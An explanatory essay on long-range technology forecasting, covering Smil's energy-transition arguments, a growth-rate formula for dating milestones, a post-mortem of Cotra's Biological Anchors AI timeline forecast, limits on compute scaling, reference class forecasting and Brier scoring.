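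He also argues from history. Coal overtook wood only around 1900. Oil took almost a century of commercial production to supply a quarter of the world's fossil fuel, and natural gas took about 130 years. He rejects the comparison with mobile phones, which replaced landlines in two or three decades, because a phone is one product while the energy system has to supply heat, movement and power for thousands of uses.

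Governments agreed to cut emissions at Kyoto in 1997, but by 2022 the fossil share of the world's energy had fallen only from 86 to 82 per cent, and fossil fuel consumption had risen by 55 per cent. These figures are Smil's strongest evidence, stronger than his claim that he has never been wrong on the big questions because he has nothing to sell.

### Solar, fossil fuels, steel and cement since 2022

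Solar power has grown faster than Smil's history of coal, oil and gas would suggest. World output has risen more than tenfold since 2015, doubling about every three years, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*. In 2025 solar met more than a quarter of the growth in energy demand, the largest share of any source. It now supplies over 8 per cent of the world's electricity, but electricity is only about 22 per cent of the energy that reaches final users, so solar provides a little under 2 per cent of that energy.

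Coal, oil and gas use all reached record highs in 2025, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). Over the previous decade, wind and solar together grew fivefold, while coal grew by 6 per cent, oil by 9 and gas by 21. Coal use was 2.8 per cent above its 2014 level, which had looked like a peak.

The fossil share of world energy fell from 91 per cent in 1986 to a record low of 86.2 per cent in 2025. Smil's earlier figure of 82 per cent is lower because statisticians used to count a unit of wind or solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel that would be needed to generate it. They now count only the electricity, and the 1986 and 2025 figures both use this newer method. The decline is slow by either method.

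Smil's comparison of tonnages overstates the work to be done. About two-thirds of the energy in fuels is lost as heat before it does anything useful. In transport, 105 units of energy go in, almost all of it from oil, and only 20 come out as movement. Electric motors waste much less, so clean electricity does not have to match the energy in the fuel it replaces. But just as many boilers and engines still have to be replaced.

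The IEA's 2026 outlook suggests that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025 and that renewables will become the largest source of energy in the early 2040s (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). If so, Smil will have been right that the shift to renewables takes decades, even though solar power grew very quickly.

Steel and cement have changed least. The IEA reports that China's steel and cement makers burned less coal in 2025, but its chemical industry burned more, so total coal use stayed flat. Most steel still starts in a blast furnace, where carbon from coal removes the oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can also remove the oxygen, so the need for coal is an engineering and economic limit. But each tonne of iron requires at least 54 kilograms of hydrogen, which takes about 2.7 megawatt-hours of electricity to make from water. Using hydrogen to make the 1.3 billion tonnes of iron that blast furnaces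 produce each year would take about 3,500 terawatt-hours. All the world's solar panels generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

Cement makers face a physical limit as well. They heat limestone to drive off carbon dioxide, and every tonne of pure limestone releases 0.44 tonnes of the gas, whatever supplies the heat. To avoid these emissions, they would have to use a rock that contains calcium but no carbon, or capture the gas. A plant at Brevik in Norway began capturing it in 2025 and can collect 400,000 tonnes a year. The world's cement industry emits more than two billion tonnes a year, so capturing it all would take at least 5,000 projects of that size.

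## Deriving a date from a limit and a growth rate

Once a forecaster knows that a limit moves and roughly how fast, one division gives a date. If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, the wait until it reaches a required level is:

years = log(required ÷ present) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

For example, yearly additions of battery storage were about 110 gigawatts in 2025. If they kept growing by 40 per cent a year, they would reach 1,000 gigawatts after log(1,000 ÷ 110) ÷ log(1.4), or 6.6 years.

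The formula can also show when a trend has to stop. If the energy efficiency of ordinary chips rose 1.5-fold a year, it would use up the 200-fold headroom that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2023 in log 200 ÷ log 1.5, or 13 years, so the trend could not last beyond about 2036. The formula gives a date even for a level that is physically impossible, so the forecaster should first check that the required level is within the limit.

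For the batteries, a mistake about the target matters about as much as a mistake about growth. Doubling the target to 2,000 gigawatts adds 2.1 years, and cutting growth from 40 to 30 per cent adds 1.8. If the quantity had to grow by a factor of a trillion, doubling the target would still add only 2.1 years. Cutting growth to 30 per cent would add 23, because the slower rate would apply over a much longer period.

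### The Biological Anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this kind of calculation to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft, usually called Biological Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when a developer could afford it. Computation is measured here in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOPs.

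Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra looked at processes that had already produced intelligence. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to about 10²⁴ over 30 years, only ten times what GPT-3 had used. Her highest anchor was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history, which was more than 10⁴⁰ operations, most of them in tiny worms called nematodes.

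Between these extremes, Cotra considered training a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. The computation needed for training depends on how long the system has to run before its success can be measured, so attempts that last an hour instead of a second take 3,600 times as much. She spread 90 per cent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that they were all much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. The middle of the range was about a trillion times the computation used to train GPT-3.

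Cotra estimated when developers would close this gap by projecting growth in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a lab doubles its computation and a new method gets the same result from half as much, effective compute rises fourfold. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 1.3 and greater spending and cheaper chips together contributing a factor of about 2.8.

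At 3.6-fold growth a year, an increase of twelve factors of ten takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years, which gives 2042. Cotra's median was later because she expected spending to grow more slowly once a training run cost a noticeable share of national income, and because the highest anchors and the reserved 10 per cent pushed the median later. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she recalled a median of about 2050 and a 15 per cent chance by 2036. Other accounts give the median as 2053.

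She described the report's estimates as "very much in flux" when she released it in *Draft report on AI timelines*. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the report as a way to set bounds on the date. But the growth rate affects the bounds as much as it affects the median, and the rate she used turned out to be much too low.

### The post-mortem

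In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander examined what had gone wrong with the Bio Anchors forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He relied on John Crox's 2025 review of a related model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023. Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox replaced the assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and its projections from companies' plans. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year.

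Cotra's assumption for all effective compute and Epoch AI's figure for computing alone are both 3.6, but this is a coincidence. Correcting Cotra's inputs one at a time shows which mattered most.

| Inputs | Algorithms | Computing | Effective compute | Years for twelve factors of ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cotra's | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Computing corrected | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 3.0 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13 |
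| Both corrected | 3.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting both inputs brings the date forward by ten years. At Cotra's growth rate, correcting the target alone would have the same effect only if she had overestimated the computation required by a factor of about 300,000.

Cotra acknowledged in her report that she had spent the least time on the most important input, the rate at which algorithms improve. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that recognise objects in photographs. By 2019 the best program needed about 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, an improvement of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3-fold, partly because researchers could optimise directly for such a narrow test and partly because a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

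If she had kept 1.7, the wait would have been 18 years instead of 22, so her adjustment explains about four of the ten years. Most of the rest came from using AlexNet as a guide. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet, a 2012 program, was an easy task, and researchers had more room to improve at the frontier.

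### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected Cotra's method. He did not think the amount of computation in brains or evolution showed how much a machine built on other principles would need. He also argued that if the existing approach could not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one before then, making the calculation irrelevant. He therefore expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, whether through the existing approach or a new one.

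Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, mostly because of the less dramatic of his two possibilities, that the existing approach would improve much faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten counts only one break in the trend since her report, in about 2024, when labs began training models to reason at length before answering, and considers it too small to be the new paradigm he had in mind.

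His doubts about the anchors are harder to settle. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so using only the middle one hardly changes the answer. That supports the average but doesn't show that the middle anchor is right. He also thinks the length of the task the system must learn hardly matters when the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. But going from one second to one year multiplies the computation by about 30 million, which takes more than 13 years at Cotra's growth rate. The target therefore did matter, and her choice of a middle value may have been lucky.

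David Schneider-Joseph found another weakness, which Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. She compared, among other things, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet she also assumed that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, which over twenty years comes to 190-fold, or 2.3 orders of magnitude, nearly the whole estimated gap.

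Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, objected that the report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper forever, developers can eventually afford any target amount. This is a fair warning about long-range forecasts, but the assumption did not make Cotra's date wrong. Nostalgebraist also made the criticism that held up best, which was that an elaborate model can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers, such as the algorithm estimate.

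Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did. He also objected that her model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. If Cotra had considered growth of 2.5-fold, 3.6-fold and 10-fold a year equally likely, a trillion-fold increase would have taken 30, 22 or 12 years, and a third of her probability would have fallen near 2032. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median of forecasts in 2026.

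Defenders of the method reply that its structure is still sound. When Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030, slightly earlier than the simple formula's 2032. This is a good argument for estimating a date from separate inputs, because critics could find the wrong input and replace it. It is much weaker evidence that the new date is right, because the corrected rates come from past years and the target is still the same informed guess. Other forecasters also expect AI around then, but they have been watching the same trends.

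The corrected growth rate is uncertain too. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, but they could not rule out any rate from twofold to sixfold. If computing grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait from 2020 is 14 years at the twofold rate and 9 years at the sixfold rate, which gives dates of 2034 and 2029.

### Whether the growth can last

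Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used for the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year, faster than in Crox's figures. They think this can continue until about 2030 without hitting a hard limit in power, chips or data. They give two figures for the total increase by then, 125-fold and about 3,000-fold. The first equals three years of fivefold growth and the second almost five, so anyone who quotes either should also give the starting year.

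Electricity is the easiest constraint to check. On current trends, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. OpenAI plans a Stargate data centre of about 1.2 gigawatts, and Meta plans one in Louisiana of more than 2 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues judge that American power projects can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts if data centres in different regions are linked together.

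A run that draws 10 gigawatts for 100 days uses 8.6 × 10¹⁶ joules. If the chips perform a trillion useful operations per joule, the run totals 8.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 860 times the 10²⁶ that the largest runs had reached by 2025. Growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that total in 4.2 years. Reaching 3,000 times the 2025 level would require a longer run, more power or chips that do about 3.5 times as much per joule. Doubling the power supply, whether on the ground or in orbit, would allow only five more months of growth.

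Chip output leaves a little more room. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that manufacturers could supply enough chips by 2030 for a training run 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's, while present growth would require enough for a run 10,000 times as large. At fivefold annual growth, training runs would use up that remaining factor of ten in 1.4 years.

New factories take three to five years to build, so they cannot quickly relieve a shortage. In that time, fivefold growth a year multiplies the computation in the largest runs by between 125 and about 3,000. A company can grow for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. But a single AI company may already own 10 to 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips, so owning all of them would increase its supply only 2.5- to 10-fold.

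Training data has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The public internet holds roughly 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text, and some models already train on nearly that much. Video could add 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens. If those were as useful as text, they would allow another five to seven and a half years of growth at this rate, but a frame of video usually contains less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also generate their own training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and less well in subjects where errors go unnoticed and build up.

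Investors may become unable or unwilling to fund larger training runs at about the same time. The largest runs cost roughly $500 million in computing by early 2026. If that rose 2.5-fold a year, a single run would cost about $300 billion, or 1 per cent of the American economy, in seven years. This economic limit could apply much sooner if AI companies earn less than their investors expect.

These constraints would all take effect within a few years of 2030, so removing one would add little time before the next. This gives a forecaster some reason to use the recent growth rate until about 2030, but not to extend it to 2040.

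Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions, breaks annual growth in effective compute into three factors: 1.5 from better hardware for the same money, 2.5 from larger investment and 3 from better algorithms. These multiply to 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. Without growth in investment, it projects that the computing cost of a fixed task would fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual decline, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

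### The acceleration in pretraining loss

The formula assumes a constant growth rate, which some of the newest data call into question. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in a text it had not seen before, then averages the results across all the tokens. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69.

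METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the data on 13 OpenAI models with help from Cotra, who now works there. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives the right token rises by about 2 per cent a year at the slower rate and about 17 per cent at the faster one. Past experience would have suggested a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computation usually lowers the loss by less than the one before.

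The acceleration does not mean that AI will arrive seven times sooner, because the formula needs a required level of loss, and nobody knows what loss a model would need to match human researchers. Loss also has a floor that no model can get below, since several words are often equally good continuations of a sentence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the floor is unknown.

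Part of the jump may be OpenAI catching up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a temporary improvement with the larger GPT-4.5. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

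A simple average shows how much this could matter. If the loss fell at the slow rate for three and a quarter years and at the fast rate for nine months, it fell by about 0.19 in four years, or 0.047 a year, which is only about twice the slow rate. A forecaster who accepts the catch-up explanation should extrapolate from a rate nearer 0.047 than 0.156. OpenAI's next few models should help test that explanation, because progress would slow if the backlog of old ideas ran out.

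The way OpenAI measured the loss may partly explain the shape of the curve. It used a small set of its own computer code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. The figures may also not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

Two broader capability indices stayed on trend while the loss did not. On 5 December METR suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which could explain the discrepancy. METR offered this only as a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

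Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the corresponding curve for Anthropic's models and stressed this omission. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This lends some support to Yudkowsky, since a forecast based on pretraining alone would have missed a large improvement.

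Progress had also accelerated earlier, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures, with progress two to three times faster among reasoning models. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, Nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, and multiplying the two doublings into a fourfold acceleration of the whole industry would be a mistake.

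### Better algorithms on the same hardware

A hardware limit such as Landauer's restricts how many operations a computer can perform, but not how much it can achieve with them. Suppose a computer has to find a name in an alphabetical list of a billion. Checking every entry in order could take a billion steps. Opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name and repeating takes at most 30, which can make the search more than 30 million times faster on the same machine.

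AI training works in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues describe better algorithms as equivalent to more hardware. If the world's computing stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still rise tenfold every 2.1 years. Training a capable AI must require some minimum amount of computation, but nobody has calculated it.

The human brain gives a rough idea of how much algorithms could still improve. By Cotra's lowest anchor, a person learns to do skilled work with about 10²⁴ operations, while the largest training runs use more than 10²⁶. That suggests at least a hundredfold improvement is possible. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of a hundred or more, and the lowest anchor leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with.

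Hardware can still slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies already use more of their computing for research and development than for anything else. Some methods also show a benefit only at large scale. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold annual estimate for the frontier.

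Patel and Han think the experiment understates the value of better designs, which mainly helped by making much larger training runs possible without breakdowns. That part of algorithmic progress would be worth little if hardware stopped growing. If most of the gain comes from better data, a data shortage would also slow the growth in effective compute, even with plenty of chips, unless models can generate enough data themselves to make up for it.

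AI systems that do research could speed up the search for algorithms, but they face limits too. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models whether such progress is self-reinforcing. Suppose an advance in AI could make researchers 10 per cent more productive, a lab manages to use half of that gain, and the next advance is 4 per cent harder to find. The ratio of the 5 per cent gain to the 4 per cent increase in difficulty is 1.25, and because this is above 1, each advance leads to a larger one. If experiments ran short of chips and the lab could use only 30 per cent of the potential gain, the ratio would fall to 0.75 and the effect would die away.

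Development time also limits progress in this model. If each new generation of AI takes six months to develop, a ratio of 1.25 can amplify progress at most 1.25-fold every six months, however many AI researchers the lab runs. Hardware limits how many copies of a finished system a lab can run, so it might train the first AI that can replace a scientist but lack the chips to run a million copies.

A cap on pretraining would likewise leave algorithms free to improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that companies under such a cap would keep discovering better methods and save them up. If the cap lasted two years and algorithms improved threefold a year, the first model trained afterwards could gain as much as it would from nine times the computation, even with no more chips. Larsen and colleagues still favour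 a cap because it would delay the most capable models, but they would like it to cover algorithmic progress too.

### Calculating a date when growth slows

A forecaster who expects growth to slow has to apply the formula in stages. From 2020 to 2030, growth of 10.7-fold a year covers 10 × log₁₀ 10.7, or 10.3 of the twelve factors of ten. The slower rate then determines how long the remaining 1.7 take. The table gives the dates for Cotra's middle target and for one a hundred times higher.

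| Growth in effective compute after 2030 | Twelve factors of ten | Fourteen factors of ten |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10.7-fold, no slowdown | 2032 | 2034 |
| 4.5-fold, investment stops growing | 2033 | 2036 |
| 3-fold, all computing stops growing | 2034 | 2038 |
| 1.3-fold, algorithms slow down as well | 2045 | 2063 |

If computing stopped growing in 2030, the date for the middle target would move back by about two years, because most of the gap would already have closed. The date for the higher target would move back by about four years. If improvement in algorithms also slowed to the 1.3-fold a year that Cotra originally assumed, the delays would be 13 and 29 years. Dates after 2030 therefore depend mostly on how fast algorithms would improve if labs could no longer test them on ever larger computers. The record since 2012 can't be used to estimate this, because the computing available for AI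 research grew throughout.

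## Stating the forecast and scoring it

A growth rate gives a single date, but not the probability that the technology will come five years early or never. To be scorable, a forecast needs an event, a deadline, a way to settle whether the event happened, and a probability. Most old forecasts lack at least one of these. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found few lessons in forecasts made ten or more years ahead, because most forecasters were vague and seldom gave their confidence as a number.

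The forecast "solar cells will get much better" is too vague to score. A scorable version would be "there is a 44 per cent chance that, by the end of 2035, a recognised laboratory will have certified a solar cell with two band gaps that converts at least 40 per cent of unconcentrated sunlight into electricity."

### From limits to probabilities

To arrive at a figure like that 44 per cent, a forecaster starts with physics. The ideal limit for a cell with two band gaps is about 45 per cent, so any higher efficiency gets a probability of zero, provided the cell meets the assumptions behind the limit. Forecasters sometimes fail to rule out impossible values. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, some predicted scores above 1.82 on a test of machine-learning research, although the maximum was 1.82, according to Epoch AI's calculation from the survey's notes.

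An efficiency of 40 per cent is below the limit, so its probability depends on base rates. The record for cells with two band gaps rose from 28.0 per cent in late 2018 to 34.9 per cent in 2025, or about one point a year. At that pace, reaching 40 per cent would take about five years. But progress often slows near a limit, and the record would have to rise from 78 to 89 per cent of the limit. Ordinary silicon cells took about 26 years, from roughly 1990 to 2016, to make the same rise relative to their own limit. If the wait is between 5 and 26 years and its logarithm is uniformly distributed, the chance that it is ten years or less is log(10 ÷ 5) ÷ log(26 ÷ 5), or 42 per cent.

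Two past cases cannot show that the wait must fall within this range. Suppose the forecaster gives the range a probability of 80 per cent and splits the rest equally between shorter and longer waits. The chance of success by 2035 becomes 10 + 0.8 × 42, or 44 per cent, close to the original 42. But the chance of success by 2030 rises from zero to 10 per cent, as does the chance that success comes after 2051 or never. Allowing for errors in the model matters most for outcomes that are nearly impossible under the model.

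The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, encountered such an outcome in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance.

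Suppose they had allowed a 10 per cent chance that the model was badly wrong, and thought the speed-up 30 per cent likely in that case. Their overall estimate would have been 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30, or 6.6 per cent. Three of those 6.6 points come from that case, so seeing the speed-up would have raised the probability that the model was badly wrong from 10 to 45 per cent.

Probabilities for different periods also have to be consistent. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each of T periods, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once is:

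P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, which compounds to 63.4 per cent over a century. Some people mistakenly add the yearly chances and get 100 per cent, while others average them and get 1 per cent. Similarly, a 10 per cent chance in every five years compounds to 41 per cent over 25 years. The yearly chance for a new technology may well rise as its parts improve, in which case the forecaster should give the rising figures.

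### Reference class forecasting

The comparison with silicon cells relied on one past case, whereas reference class forecasting uses many. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed the method from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as a remedy for the planning fallacy. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its general form. The battery company's use of nine past projects to correct its building schedule is one example. The past projects have to be numerous enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one for a fair comparison.

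Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, was then asked how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years, and he thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

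In Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 per cent for railways, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 per cent for roads. Railways also attracted 51.4 per cent fewer passengers than forecast. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data caused the errors, they would average out to about zero and shrink as methods improved. Instead, the cost estimates were too low on average and had not improved in 70 years.

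The size of the correction depends on how much risk the builder will accept. Guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British government in 2004 added 40 per cent to early estimates for railways to give an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent to give an 80 per cent chance. The first project to use the method was Edinburgh's Tram Line 2, which planners expected to cost £320 million, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013). That figure included about £65 million for overruns, so the correction applied to the remaining £255 million. The corrected estimates were £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. Nobody can score this forecast, because the city combined parts of two planned lines into one shortened route, which opened in 2014 and cost £776 million.

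Some researchers, including the construction specialist Peter Love, object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the decision to build, before the design is settled. Part of the extra cost may therefore pay for a bigger or better project. If so, his corrections are suitable only for estimates made at the same early stage.

An average can also hide the main risk. Flyvbjerg's wider database has a mean cost overrun of 62 per cent, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, but some kinds of project have far more extreme overruns than others. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 kinds and finds the most extreme overruns in information technology (IT). According to the writer Aaron Percival's summary of the figures, only 41 per cent of IT projects went over budget, but 18 per cent exceeded their budgets by more than half, and the average overrun in that group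 was 453 per cent.

The typical IT project stays within its budget. But if the other projects met their budgets on average, the worst 18 per cent would bring the mean overrun to 82 per cent. A company planning a single project needs to know that it has about an 18 per cent chance of a disaster, which on average costs five and a half times the estimate. It learns little from the typical result or the mean overrun.

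Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. There are no records of how long fusion power plants take to build, for example, although a forecaster could use records of other large power plants for the construction stage. Sometimes several classes seem to fit. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, could not tell whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the earlier one. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that his forecasts were often halfway between the two and that the faster pace continued.

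### Combining steps and routes

Without a good reference class, a forecaster can divide the work into steps and estimate each one's chance of success. If a project has five required steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of completing them all is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If three independent projects take different routes to the same goal, and each has a 33 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent.

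The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimistic forecasters tend to show that one design will fail, although the goal is out of reach only if every design fails. In 1944, for example, Manhattan Project physicists found that plutonium made in reactors would not work in the gun-type bomb they had planned. They switched to a design that compressed the plutonium with explosives, and tested it successfully a year later.

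Optimistic forecasters often skip steps. Someone who thinks of only three of the five steps will estimate a 51 per cent chance that a single route succeeds and an 88 per cent chance that at least one of three routes does. Inventors may be especially likely to overlook the later steps, such as getting a licence, building a factory and finding customers.

Gwern accepts that a law of physics can block every route at once, and that one step with no known alternative can nearly do the same. But Gwern's main examples of parallel routes, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, both succeeded and had enormous budgets, so they do not show how often such programmes fail or how many routes an ordinary company could afford to try.

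Routes, like the options for Drexler's subsystems, are rarely independent, because they may share a step such as regulatory approval. The table gives the chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds when each has five steps and every step has an 80 per cent chance of success.

| Steps shared by all three routes | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 57% |
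| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |

Within a single route, dependence between steps can raise the chance of success. Suppose half of all teams are strong, with a 95 per cent chance at each step, and half are weak, with a 65 per cent chance. The average chance per step is still 80 per cent, but a randomly chosen team has a 44 per cent chance of completing all five steps, instead of 33. A team that has completed four steps is probably a strong one, so its chance at the fifth is about 90 per cent. Forecasters should therefore estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. But if the same team runs all three routes, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 70 to 65 per cent, because a weak team is likely to fail at all of them.

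Problems can also spread from one part of a project to another. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues studied 5,392 IT projects and found that extreme overruns were far more common than a bell curve would predict. In their computer simulation, a fault in one component could cause problems in connected components, and these chain reactions produced a similar pattern. The simulation shows that chain reactions could explain the extreme overruns, but not that they caused them in the real projects.

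### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

Todd gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank by December 2027. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of them, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd's score is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86.

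With this rule, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 7 per cent has an expected score of 0.065 if they state 7 per cent, 0.070 if they state zero and 0.082 if they state 20 per cent.

A single bad score does not prove that a forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 7 per cent chance should happen 7 times in 100. Todd has better evidence for calling his own estimate "woefully off", because AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, so the result was not a fluke. Many AI researchers also underestimated AI's progress. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 of them was that AI would not solve such a problem until about 2054.

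The Brier score penalises extreme confidence fairly lightly. A forecast of 1 per cent would have scored 0.98, not much worse than the 0.86 for the 7 per cent forecast, although it treats the event as seven times less likely. A logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, with 2.7 for the 7 per cent forecast and 4.6 for the 1 per cent one. This score is infinite if an event happens after a forecaster has given it zero probability, which is a good reason to check the premises of a physical limit before forecasting zero.

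Scores also need a baseline. If one event in ten happens, a person who answers 10 per cent every time gets an average of 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions. If half the events happen, the best average from giving the same answer every time is 0.25. An average of 0.15 is therefore worse than the baseline in the first case and better in the second.

### Boomsters, doomsters and foxes

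The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether a forecaster's outlook affects accuracy. From the 1980s he collected probability forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Among other groups, he compared "boomsters", who trusted human ingenuity to overcome shortages, with "doomsters", who expected growth to run into natural limits. The optimists tended to be more accurate, according to Swedroe's summary in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*.

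This finding only weakly supports optimism about technology. Most of the forecasts concerned governments and economies and extended no more than five years ahead. During the period they covered, the Cold War ended peacefully and most rich economies grew, which may have favoured optimistic forecasters.

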